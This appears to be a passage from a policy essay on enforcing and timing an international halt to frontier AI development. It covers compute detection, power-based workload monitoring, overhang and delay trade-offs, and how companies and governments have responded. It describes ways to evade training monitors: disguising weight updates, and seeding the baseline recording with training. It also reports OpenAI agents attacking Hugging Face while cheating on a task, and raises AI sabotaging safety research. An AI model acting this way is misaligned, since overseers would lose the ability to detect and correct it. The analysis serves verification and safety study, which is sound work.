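Parshall estimates that 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kW on average. Suppose a cheat scatters 16-chip clusters among them at random, and inspectors always recognise a cluster when they see one. The formula then gives the number of visits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one:

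| Hidden clusters | Chips in total | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 20,000 | 2,300 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 28,000 |
| 20 | 320 | 131,000 |
| 1 | 16 | 896,000 |

American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year, so the first two rows are realistic. Electricity records would rule out most buildings, which would reduce the number of visits. The network with the most chips is also the easiest to find.

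A secret project would need many people, and any of them might talk. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects whistleblowers and spies to be the best means of finding such projects. He suggests rewarding informants as the US financial regulator does. It gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to informants' families. But they can't control when someone will defect. The defection that revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme didn't come until 1989.

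### Telling permitted use from forbidden training

The MIRI draft would let owners keep running existing models, so inspectors at a registered site would have to distinguish that work from training, which uses the same chips. Unlike running a model, training repeatedly updates the model's weights, and each update changes how much power the chip draws.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded five-second samples while it ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. A program trained on these samples distinguished training, ordinary AI use and other work with 97% accuracy. When they tried to disguise training, the most effective method mixed small weight updates into ordinary use, which reduced detection to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding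 a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a violator would need more time or more chips.

Scher and Thiergart proposed a way to detect cheating without needing examples of it. Inspectors record the permitted work and treat anything that looks different as suspicious. Kimpson (2026) tested this approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. On one H200 GPU, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

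The weak point is the inspectors' first recording. If the owner secretly trains a model during it, the monitor learns to treat training as normal. Kimpson found that adding 18 samples of training to 340 samples of permitted work completely hid one kind of cheating, without any warning that the monitor had failed. The test was also limited to a tiny model on one chip. The evidence for whole data centres is thinner, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) relies on simulated power readings.

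Inspectors could also rerun part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. Each side would have to believe that nobody had tampered with the chips there, which could take years to arrange. Alternatively, inspectors could restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of about 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Such a group can run a model that answers users' questions in text, but it can't exchange weight updates fast enough to take part in a large training run. This needs only modified network equipment, visits and cameras, so it is one of the best choices if a halt comes soon. It would hamper permitted work with video, and a new training method that exchanges less data could defeat it.

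If inspectors are still unsure, they can switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort at known sites. But the owner would then lose the use of existing AI, which is most of the benefit of joining the draft agreement.

### Research that needs little compute

Limits on chips do little to stop people from finding better ways to use them. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s. The draft would let anyone keep a cluster twice that size without registering it. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters in the world.

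Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers trying to improve the most advanced AI need bigger tests, which are easier to notice. Inspectors could also read the code for any training on registered chips and reject unfamiliar methods. A secret discovery would then be useful mainly to someone who also had a large secret cluster.

Scher lists 28 ways to police research, including interviews, resident auditors and software that scans a company's code for forbidden work. Some of the precedents for these methods are weaker than they look. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives members a right to short-notice inspections anywhere, but none has ever used it. Criminal penalties might achieve more than inspections, because most people obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and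 10% of its earlier level.

That guess depends on how much of the work needs people. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough to keep track of. But anyone with the weights of an AI model that can do research can copy it, and using models in place of researchers leaves fewer people who might report a secret project. Scher warns that once AI systems are good enough at this work, such a project will need only compute. A halt that began now would already face some of this problem. Software could screen what people ask models to do on registered chips, but not on hidden ones. Scher is uncertain how well countries could verify a research ban.

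### How long a compute limit would last

Suppose a dangerous capability now takes *R* units of compute to train, the largest run a cheat can get away with is *F*, and better methods divide the amount needed by *k* each year. After *t* years the capability takes *R* / *k*^*t*. The limit stops working when this falls to *F*, which happens after

*t* = log(*R* / *F*) / log(*k*) years

Nobody knows *R*, so the ratios in this table are only illustrative.

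| *k* | What it would mean | Limit holds if *R*/*F* = 100 | Limit holds if *R*/*F* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Research about twice as fast as the usual estimate | 2 years | 3 years |
| 3 | The usual estimate for recent years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 1.5 | A ban that slows research by about 60% | 11 years | 17 years |
| 1.12 | A ban that slows research by 90% | 42 years | 63 years |

The best current estimate of *k* for training is about 3. Scher and Thiergart take it from a 2024 study of language models, and Parshall still uses it for today's rate. The estimate may now be too low, because AI has taken over so much of the research since then. Doubling the pace of research squares *k*, so a *k* of 3 would become 9.

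A research ban could make more difference than a strict limit on chips. Parshall borrows the assumption that *k* would be 1.5 under an agreement like MIRI's. Scher's more optimistic guess is that *k* would be about 1.12 if research fell to 10% of its earlier level and progress fell in proportion. Both figures are guesses, and neither allows for a sudden discovery. Another sevenfold jump like the one from the transformer would use up nearly five of the 17 years.

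Enforcers could keep lowering *F*, but they would have to find smaller and smaller projects. A single site for Parshall's 10^27 FLOP run would draw about 32 MW today, which satellites could easily detect. Apart from data centres, only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power to disguise it. With *k* at 3, the same capability would need less than 10 MW after about a year. After less than four years, a cheat would need 20 small clusters instead of 1,250, and inspectors choosing sites at random would have to make 131,000 visits instead of 2,300. With *k* at 1.5, the same drop in clusters would take about ten years.

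Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips will fail before the other parts of verification. Tracking new chips and watching known sites should work longer. This favours registering chips early, even without a halt, because inspectors don't have to search for a chip they have tracked since it left the factory. Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that their draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but that AI progress could weaken it.

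### False alarms and missed violations

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose inspectors test 1,000 sites, ten of which hide a forbidden project, and the test catches 90% of real projects but wrongly flags 5% of the other sites. It would flag nine sites with forbidden projects and about 50 without, so an enforcer that bombed every flagged site would be wrong about 85% of the time.

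A second, independent check with the same accuracy would make suspicions much more reliable. About eight guilty sites and two or three innocent ones would fail both checks, so 77% of the remaining suspects would be guilty. But requiring a site to fail both would lower the chance of catching any given guilty site from 90% to 81%.

At the false-alarm rate in Kimpson's test, a data centre with a sensor on each of 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could cut that number sharply by reacting only when many chips look suspicious together, since a large training run needs many chips at once. Kimpson stresses that an alarm shows only that a chip is doing something its owner didn't declare, and ordinary non-AI work also set off alarms in the test. He compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

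If ten projects are hidden and enforcers have an independent 90% chance of catching each, the chance that they catch all ten is only 35%. A project that escapes could gain a lead over everyone who obeyed, or lose control of its AI. Because other states will know this, suspicion alone could lead them to start secret projects of their own.

The hardest case is a state that refuses the second check, because it may be hiding a violation or may only want to keep inspectors out of a military site that has nothing to do with forbidden AI. If states refused the check at every guilty site in the example and at half of the innocent ones, only 27% of the refusals would involve guilty sites. An enforcer that treated refusal as proof and attacked would hit an innocent site nearly three times out of four, and that site could be a military one in a country with nuclear weapons.

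## What a halt would do to the timing of safety work

Even a fully enforced halt would only delay AI development, and AI would be just as dangerous afterwards unless people used the time to make it safer. Supporters say that safety research, security and law have fallen behind AI capabilities and need time to catch up. Some critics expect safety research to stall if researchers have no new models to study. They also fear that development would restart with a sudden jump in capabilities, or under less careful developers.

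### The case for more time

Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* divides safe development into three abilities: making each new level of AI safe, judging how risky the next level is, and holding back when necessary. If developers can build a model in one year but need three to learn to control it, they need two more years for safety work than building the model takes.

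In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that a delay of even a couple of years would be valuable. Researchers and officials would get more done, and relations between rival countries might improve. Public opinion can also change quickly, as it did about covid in February 2020, so support for a longer delay could grow during a short one.

Grace doubts that delays have to be short. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Governments have also held back human cloning. She thinks even badly informed regulation can slow an industry, because obstructing something takes much less understanding than making it work. Her examples show that societies can put off valuable technology for decades, but they are weaker evidence that a halt under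 threat would last, because a country that allowed vaccine trials would not have gained a military advantage.

Some of the work that needs time doesn't depend on new models. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, warns that American companies are far from being able to keep foreign governments from stealing their models. If these companies race to superhuman AI, China could have it soon afterwards. The group thinks that slowing down while improving security might even leave the United States with a larger lead. Legislatures and the public could also use the time to decide how they want people to use AI.

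### Research without new models

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued the opposite in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Engineers rarely get a complex system right on the first try, so they watch it fail, correct it and try again. A pause in 2023 would have left safety researchers with nothing stronger to test than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, which Belrose thought developers could already align quite well.

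As evidence, she points to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Safety researchers then had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they mostly did theoretical work and toy experiments. She considers much of that work irrelevant to modern AI and writes that MIRI, which led it, has since admitted failure.

This history shows that safety research went badly before capable models existed, but a halt today would leave researchers with the models developers have already built. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, which is much the same reason Belrose gave. Amodei compared studying those models to learn about dangerous AI to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He considers today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks developers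 could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even a year or two more before AI reached critical capabilities, and they used that time for alignment research.

Amodei wants to gain that time through pacing, but his argument also supports a short halt. It is less convincing for a long one, because researchers would begin with faults they can see in existing models and later have to guess at faults that appear only in more capable ones. Belrose's objection therefore becomes stronger with each year of a halt. Amodei's figure of a year or two is also a personal judgement, since nobody has measured how quickly alignment research reduces the risk.

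Belrose adds that alignment research and capabilities research are almost inseparable. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, made them better behaved and much more useful. She expects governments to require approval for safety experiments during a pause, which would slow them as drug regulation slows medicine. This problem would arise under the MIRI draft because it bans some research that makes AI more capable.

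The AI Futures Project suggests making companies publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety allowance to improve its products would then be helping its competitors too. This could work well among American companies, but in a worldwide halt, publication would also help anyone with a hidden cluster.

Belrose is more optimistic than supporters of a halt about how AI will turn out without one. Developers can read and change every connection in a neural network, and she thinks training would almost surely weaken any secret plan to kill people, because such a plan would not improve the model's scores. A commenter replied that nobody can yet distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in training. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face are another reason for doubt, because they were trying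 to cheat on a task and the attack could have raised their score.

### Overhang

An overhang of unused chips and ideas doesn't always lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a jump happens only if the limit on development ends suddenly or someone evades it, and only if developers can then catch up with where they would have been without the limit.

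If the available compute grows *g*-fold a year during a halt of *T* years, the largest possible jump in compute afterwards is

*g*^*T*

At *g* = 2 and *T* = 3, the jump is eightfold. Better training methods make it larger. The table uses two rates from the discussion of hidden projects for how fast these methods improve, threefold a year as in recent years and 1.5-fold a year under a research ban.

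| During a three-year halt | Growth in chips | Gain from better methods | Combined jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and research continue | 8 | 27 | 216 |
| Chip production continues, a ban slows research | 8 | 3.4 | 27 |
| Chip production stops, research continues | 1 | 27 | 27 |
| Chip production stops, a ban slows research | 1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The jump of 216 is no larger than the growth that would have happened over the same three years without a halt. An overhang is dangerous because that growth might arrive within months, leaving people less time to notice and correct faults. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from such sudden advances.

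Most of the pause proposals she had in mind did not restrict hardware. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow sixteenfold during a ten-year pause. The MIRI draft would restrict chip improvements as well as training and research, so it would leave a smaller overhang than the pauses she criticised.

In practice the jump would probably be smaller than the formula gives. AI Impacts contrasts a world where developers catch up completely with one where they resume at the old rate, and expects the outcome to fall somewhere between. Developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one, and they wouldn't learn this while their chips sat idle. AI also attracts the researchers who improve it and earns the money that pays for more chips. A halt would weaken both effects, though less so if companies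 could still sell access to existing models.

Some opponents of a pause fear the reverse of an overhang. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause would end the momentum of investment and bring an "AI winter", a long period of little funding and slow progress. If that is right, *g* would fall sharply during the halt and the jump would be much smaller. A critic therefore can't consistently predict both a collapse in chip investment and a huge stock of new chips.

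Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that the world would take an extremely long time to restart AI after a halt. She compares the worry to refusing to let someone put out your burning clothes in case you never get warm again. People are unlikely to forget a technology as valuable as its supporters expect AI to be, although rebuilding the industry might take years.

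### Lifting the limit in steps

A government could lift the limit on compute gradually. If the legal limit rises *r*-fold a year, it catches up with the available compute after

*t* = *T* × log(*g*) / (log(*r*) − log(*g*)) years

After the three-year halt with *g* = 2, a limit that rises fourfold a year takes three years to catch up, and one that triples takes about five. Developers would still advance faster than without the halt, as Belrose points out, but they would have years to adjust instead of facing an eightfold jump at once. If the limit only doubled each year, it would never catch up, and most of the chips would remain unavailable for training.

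Under that last option, which looks safest, anyone who broke the agreement could still use the spare chips. The AI Futures Project calls such compute "dry tinder" and worries that it could cause very rapid progress if an international agreement collapsed. Its proposed agreement therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", meant to stop either side from racing with the spare compute if the deal fails.

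A halt can be lifted gradually only while its enforcers are still in control. If a nuclear-armed state ignored the threat and nobody attacked it, other states would have little reason to keep to a timetable for lifting the halt. The capacity for AI progress that built up during the halt (the overhang) is therefore more likely to be used all at once if the halt fails than if it succeeds.

The number of copies of an AI that people can run could also jump after a halt. A commenter on the AI Impacts article estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs but that one copy can run on about eight. On those figures, the chips that trained it could run 1,250 copies, and eight times as many chips could run 10,000. If developers trained a new model after a halt, they could therefore put a very large number of copies to work from the first day.

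### How long a delay is worth having

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith weighs what one more year of delay would gain against the benefits of safe superintelligence it would postpone, such as cures for disease and protection from nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

Let *A* be the chance of an AI catastrophe if development resumes now, and *A*′ the chance if it resumes in a year. Let *d* be the chance of dying during that year from something safe superintelligence would have prevented. Waiting is worthwhile if

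*A* − *A*′ > *d* × (1 − *A*′)

For a person alive today, Carlsmith sets *d* at about 0.75% a year, roughly the world's yearly death rate. For humanity as a whole, he sets it at 0.1%, his assumed yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks each added year could quite easily do this for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

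The table applies the formula to an AI risk that starts at 20%. It assumes that superintelligence would remove the other dangers completely and that the halt itself would cause no harm.

| Share of the remaining AI risk that research removes each year | Years worth waiting, counting people alive today | Years worth waiting, counting humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7 | 14 |
| 10% | 10 | 29 |
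| 2% | 0 | About 70 |

The last row is close to what Belrose expects. If research almost stalls, even a one-year delay leaves people alive today worse off. Someone who puts great weight on future generations would still wait for decades, but nobody knows how to keep a halt going for 70 years.

Keeping up a threat of war would also shorten the best delay. If the threat added one percentage point a year to the chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, the best delay in the first row would fall from 14 years to six. Growing danger from biological weapons during the halt would shorten the delay too. Medical AI that saved lives during the halt would reduce the harm from waiting.

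Carlsmith concludes that a wiser and better-coordinated world would hold back superintelligence for several years. He thinks a large coalition in the real world could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years, but that better methods could then make hidden compute too powerful. He expects those first years to be the most useful anyway, because researchers would solve the easiest problems first.

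He also warns against refusing to resume until AI is proven safe. In the table's first row, people alive today should stop waiting while the AI risk is still 2.7%. The MIRI draft's requirement of an established consensus on safety could easily keep a halt in place after further waiting had begun to do more harm than good.

### Halting early or late

A year of safety research should be more productive when the available models closely resemble the dangerous ones. As an invented example, suppose a year of work on today's models lowers the risk by one percentage point, and a year of work on models that are almost dangerous lowers it by four. Suppose also that without a halt, developers would spend two years at that last stage. Halting too soon would then keep researchers on models where each year of work lowers the risk less.

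A two-year halt now would gain two points. If an overhang then shortened the last stage from two years to one, the world would lose four points, for a net loss of two. A two-year halt at the last stage would gain eight. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* similarly warns that pausing and restarting too early could leave less time when it matters most. It favors adjustable measures, such as a compute limit that rises each year or a tax whose rate can change.

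However, a government that waits may fail to stop in time. In the example, waiting beats halting now only if a late halt has more than a 25% chance of succeeding, and that threshold rises if failure brings extra danger. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares late stopping to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The driver might know exactly where the edge is and still find the brakes weaker than expected. Thieves could also steal a company's new research methods before it had built anything dangerous.

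In 2022 Grace considered several arguments for developing AI faster early on. Steady progress might prevent any one developer from getting far ahead, and a country with a limited lead might do better to save its delay for later. She found these arguments plausible but thought each could turn out either way. In November 2026 she took a firmer view, writing that the harm from too much regulation is minuscule compared with the harm from too little.

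The argument for waiting to halt development is weaker than it was in 2022, because today's models already show some of the behaviour that worries researchers. It still matters for an enforced halt, which governments may be able to attempt only once. If they devote years of diplomacy and risk war to impose a halt too early, they may be unable to organise another when it would do the most good.

### How much time milder measures gain

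Governments and companies can also gain time without stopping development. The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time, using a model of AI progress in which AI increasingly helps to build better AI. Its two milestones are a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which could fully automate AI research, and a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which could do nearly all white-collar work.

Amodei has proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for this proposal and two smaller steps. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of limiting the share of a company's compute that it may use to make AI more capable.

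| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 14 days, kept up as AI research accelerates | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Cap of 15% on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to the period of very rapid AI self-improvement |

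The six-week delay gains so little because researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime and can use the improvements when the run starts. A waiting period, by contrast, applies to every new model and interrupts the process by which each one speeds up work on the next.

The compute cap would slow software progress more because it restricts experiments directly. Larsen and Dean's example company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. Cutting this to 15% would roughly halve the speed of software progress if research labour stayed the same, according to the formula Tadepalli borrows. The slowdown would be greater if the company also had to run fewer AI researchers.

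All these estimates are very uncertain. Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges, and the estimate for the longest wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model. He also thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect of delaying pretraining. AI research has never been fully automated, so the results can't be checked against past cases. The finding that mild measures achieve little also fits the AI Futures Project's preference for much stronger ones.

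*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different model, in which limits on compute slow progress more. It measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete. If compute grows half as fast, the growth rate of task length also halves, so an advance that would have taken two years takes four. This result assumes that AI doesn't start improving its own software quickly enough for progress to accelerate sharply without more chips. That assumption is less safe than it was in 2025, now that AI does so much of the research.

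### Why the AI Futures Project wants many years

Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. Amodei believes the right choices can make it that small, and Lifland understands him to mean that the United States could do this without relying much on other countries. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work and moderate caution will be enough.

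American companies can't gain much time for safety work by stopping alone. The AI Futures Project puts China four to eight months behind, and estimates that it would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. An international agreement might gain years or even decades.

The group would start with a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then negotiate, and Lifland names three plans for what might follow:

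- Plan A is an international slowdown, which the group describes in a scenario called *AI 2040*. Lawfare presents it as a policy path to delaying superintelligence.
- Plan S is the agreement that MIRI drafted.
- Plan B is for use if China is determined to race whatever happens. The United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down.

The first step involves no threat, but China could use an American pause to catch up. Plan B could also come to resemble the strikes Stokes considers, depending on how the United States tried to slow China.

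Even one extra year for safety work could matter a great deal. The AI Futures Project supposes that development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that strict domestic limits on risk might cut this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If so, the country could nearly halve the danger without threatening force. A halt imposed by threat should be credited only with reducing the remaining 40%, though 40% would still be an extraordinary risk to accept.

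### A sudden halt compared with pacing

Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) considers it a blunder to halt AI and later resume in a worse position. Pacing lets a government slow down when it thinks safety work is falling behind and speed up when it is satisfied with that work. Scott Alexander's 2023 survey of the debate, *Pause For Thought* (Astral Codex Ten), says the position could be worse after a pause because of an overhang or because rivals ignored the pause and caught up.

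Belrose lists further ways this might happen after a pause that covers only some countries. The least careful researchers would move to countries without a ban, or work remotely for companies there. Illegal laboratories could rent foreign chips, and they would probably spend less on safety than legal ones. As foreign rivals caught up, governments would come under pressure to end the pause quickly, whether or not researchers had solved any safety problems. A worldwide halt would prevent most of this if it held.

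The main advantage of a sudden halt is simplicity. The AI Futures Project would use a temporary pause in the United States until better rules were ready. Companies could use all their compute to serve customers but none to improve models. Auditors would then switch to more flexible rules, such as requiring companies to reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, or to use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

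Its preferred system would eventually have outside assessors estimate each company's risk and stop it from exceeding a set level. Such rules could require a company to withdraw a misaligned model, which a general slowdown does not do. They also depend on honest and competent assessors. Westover argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so companies under commercial pressure might get approval to continue as before.

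Rival countries would find it harder to agree on flexible rules than companies in one country would. Carlsmith points out that an international body approving a new American model might need to see how it works, and the body's Chinese staff could pass what they learned to a secret project at home. A country that imposed a halt on others by force could avoid this by approving its own models itself, but that would concentrate power in the way Carlsmith fears.

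### Whether AI can speed up safety research

A year-long halt would be more useful if AI could do several years' worth of safety research in that time. Carlsmith considers this a central purpose of restraint, because human researchers are few and slow.

Suppose, for illustration, that today's researchers would need 20 years to make superintelligence safe, and that the formula for software progress also holds for safety research. If AI increased research labour tenfold, the work would take a little under six years. If companies also raised the share of compute they use for this research from 4% to 25%, it would take about two and a half years (4% is about what Larsen and Dean's example company uses for all non-capabilities research). Different expectations of how much AI will help can therefore explain much of the gap between Amodei's year or two and Lifland's many years.

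Without a halt or a slowdown, AI that speeds up safety research would speed up capabilities research too, so safety research might get no closer to catching up. Restraint would let governments direct AI labour towards safety research and away from capabilities research. AI systems that can do useful research therefore strengthen the case for a short period of restraint and weaken the case for one that lasts decades.

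People might not be able to trust safety research done largely by an AI, because the AI could sabotage it or train the next model to share its own aims. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project suggests using older models, which may be less able to deceive people but are also worse researchers. If people had to check every important result themselves, their speed would still limit the work.

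Yudkowsky and Soares would instead use a halt to make people more intelligent and then have them solve alignment. Carlsmith expects biological methods to take more than a decade. Computer copies of human brains could work much faster, but he thinks the technology is still far off and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. This plan would need a much longer halt than one that relies on AI researchers.

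Using AI for safety research requires chips, and an unprepared halt might leave few of them running. The AI Futures Project says that countries without good inspection methods might each have to shut down most of their GPUs temporarily, because they could not otherwise be sure that nobody was training a new model. Safety researchers would then lose much of their access to the models they need to study, and most of the AI labour that could have shortened the delay.

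## How governments, companies and the public have responded to calls to stop or slow

Threats of force would be unnecessary if AI developers stopped when asked. Campaigners, employees and company heads have called for a pause or slowdown several times since 2023, and the responses show what companies and governments will do without being threatened. Chinese commentators' reactions in September 2026 to an American suggestion of bombing data centres give a first indication of how people abroad would interpret such a threat.

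### The 2023 letter

The open letter that Musk and Wozniak signed in March 2023 came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank and campaign group. As Roussel and colleagues recount, it asked developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if developers didn't agree quickly, but proposed no penalty for developers who continued training.

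The leading companies carried on, and Musk himself launched a new AI company, xAI, that July. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, points out that outsiders organised the letter and that no core staff of the leading companies took part. It is hard to infer the companies' motives from the letter's failure, because a company would have kept training if it thought the danger was small or if it feared the danger but expected its rivals to continue.

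About 60% of the public supported the six-month pause, according to Roussel and colleagues, but no government ordered one. Governments responded instead by setting up institutes to test AI models.

### The 2026 petition

The *Pacing the Frontier* petition appeared on 28 July 2026, about a week after the attack on Hugging Face. This time insiders wrote the request, and it was milder. They asked for tools to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the total later reached 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

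Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition from their official accounts. In a conditional statement reported by Huxiu, OpenAI said it expects that AI may at some point speed up the development of frontier models so much that the world has to control the pace, and it offered to join American-led work on ways to do that. Google had made no official statement by the next day, though Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already suggested an American-led international body that could slow the whole industry if necessary. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed the petition, though Meta's chief scientist signed it. Zuckerberg considered predictions of doom and centralised control more dangerous than the AI they were aimed at.

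These endorsements are weaker evidence of restraint than they seem, because companies would sincerely sign a request to bind everyone whether they were in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma they would keep racing until somebody bound them all, while in a trust dilemma they would stop once they trusted each other enough. A company giving something up before its rivals did would be more informative.

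OpenAI may have slowed down voluntarily in July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause must have had some cost, and no outsider had threatened OpenAI. But the company also had selfish reasons to stop and look for the fault, because its agents had just broken into someone else's systems. OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September.

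### Amodei's plan and what the companies did

On 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity, Amodei published a plan in three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
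3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The plan contains no threat of force. Anthropic committed to its first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Amodei wanted government support for the second, partly because some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems. For the third, he suggested several levels of agreement, described in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be the hardest. Amodei compared this limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side keep its deterrent.

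Musk replied within hours that "Dario is right". Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. He also said the company could start work on safety without waiting for a new law or an exemption from competition rules.

Both companies have since acted on the first step. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

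This is cooperation without coercion, and it could help with a later slowdown. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, mutual pacing is easier to sustain when each firm learns quickly what its rival has done, and evaluators inside both companies could help them learn sooner. Evaluators would help less with a halt that had to bind a foreign government, because a state can expel them or hide a military project from them.

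Letting evaluators in is also a much smaller concession than slowing down, and there is little sign that either company has slowed. *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, lists Anthropic's recent compute purchases, including a $35 billion deal with Lambda, a $45 billion deal with Nscale, and more than $100 billion promised to Amazon over ten years. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Reuters reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion. In November Anthropic released its record-setting Claude Fable 5.2.

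Some of this is compatible with what Amodei promised. His version of pacing allows training to continue, and companies need chips to serve customers and study safety as well as to build better models. GPT-6 Astra also came out before his essay, so its release broke no commitment. Still, two months later Amodei was proposing legal speed limits, which suggests the companies had not managed to agree on binding limits among themselves. OpenAI gave up something of commercial value when it put off its own share sale for the year, saying it was continuing its safety work. Outsiders can't tell how much safety influenced that decision.

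So far, companies have voluntarily accepted outside scrutiny but have mostly left it to governments to set the pace of development. This supports the claim that competition discourages companies from slowing down alone. It doesn't show that a threat of force is needed to slow them down, since a domestic law would bind all the American companies at once.

### The American government

President Donald Trump rejected the idea two days after Amodei's essay. He wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) also describes Trump telephoning Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage. Over speakerphone, Trump told the audience that nothing Amodei had said would stop American progress. At the UN the following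 week, he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

His government then took a milder line towards companies at home. On 29 September Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Meta agreed even though Zuckerberg had opposed the petition, so some companies will accept requests from a president that they would refuse from employees. The companies may not have felt free to decline, because all six want the government's goodwill on matters such as chip exports and new data centres.

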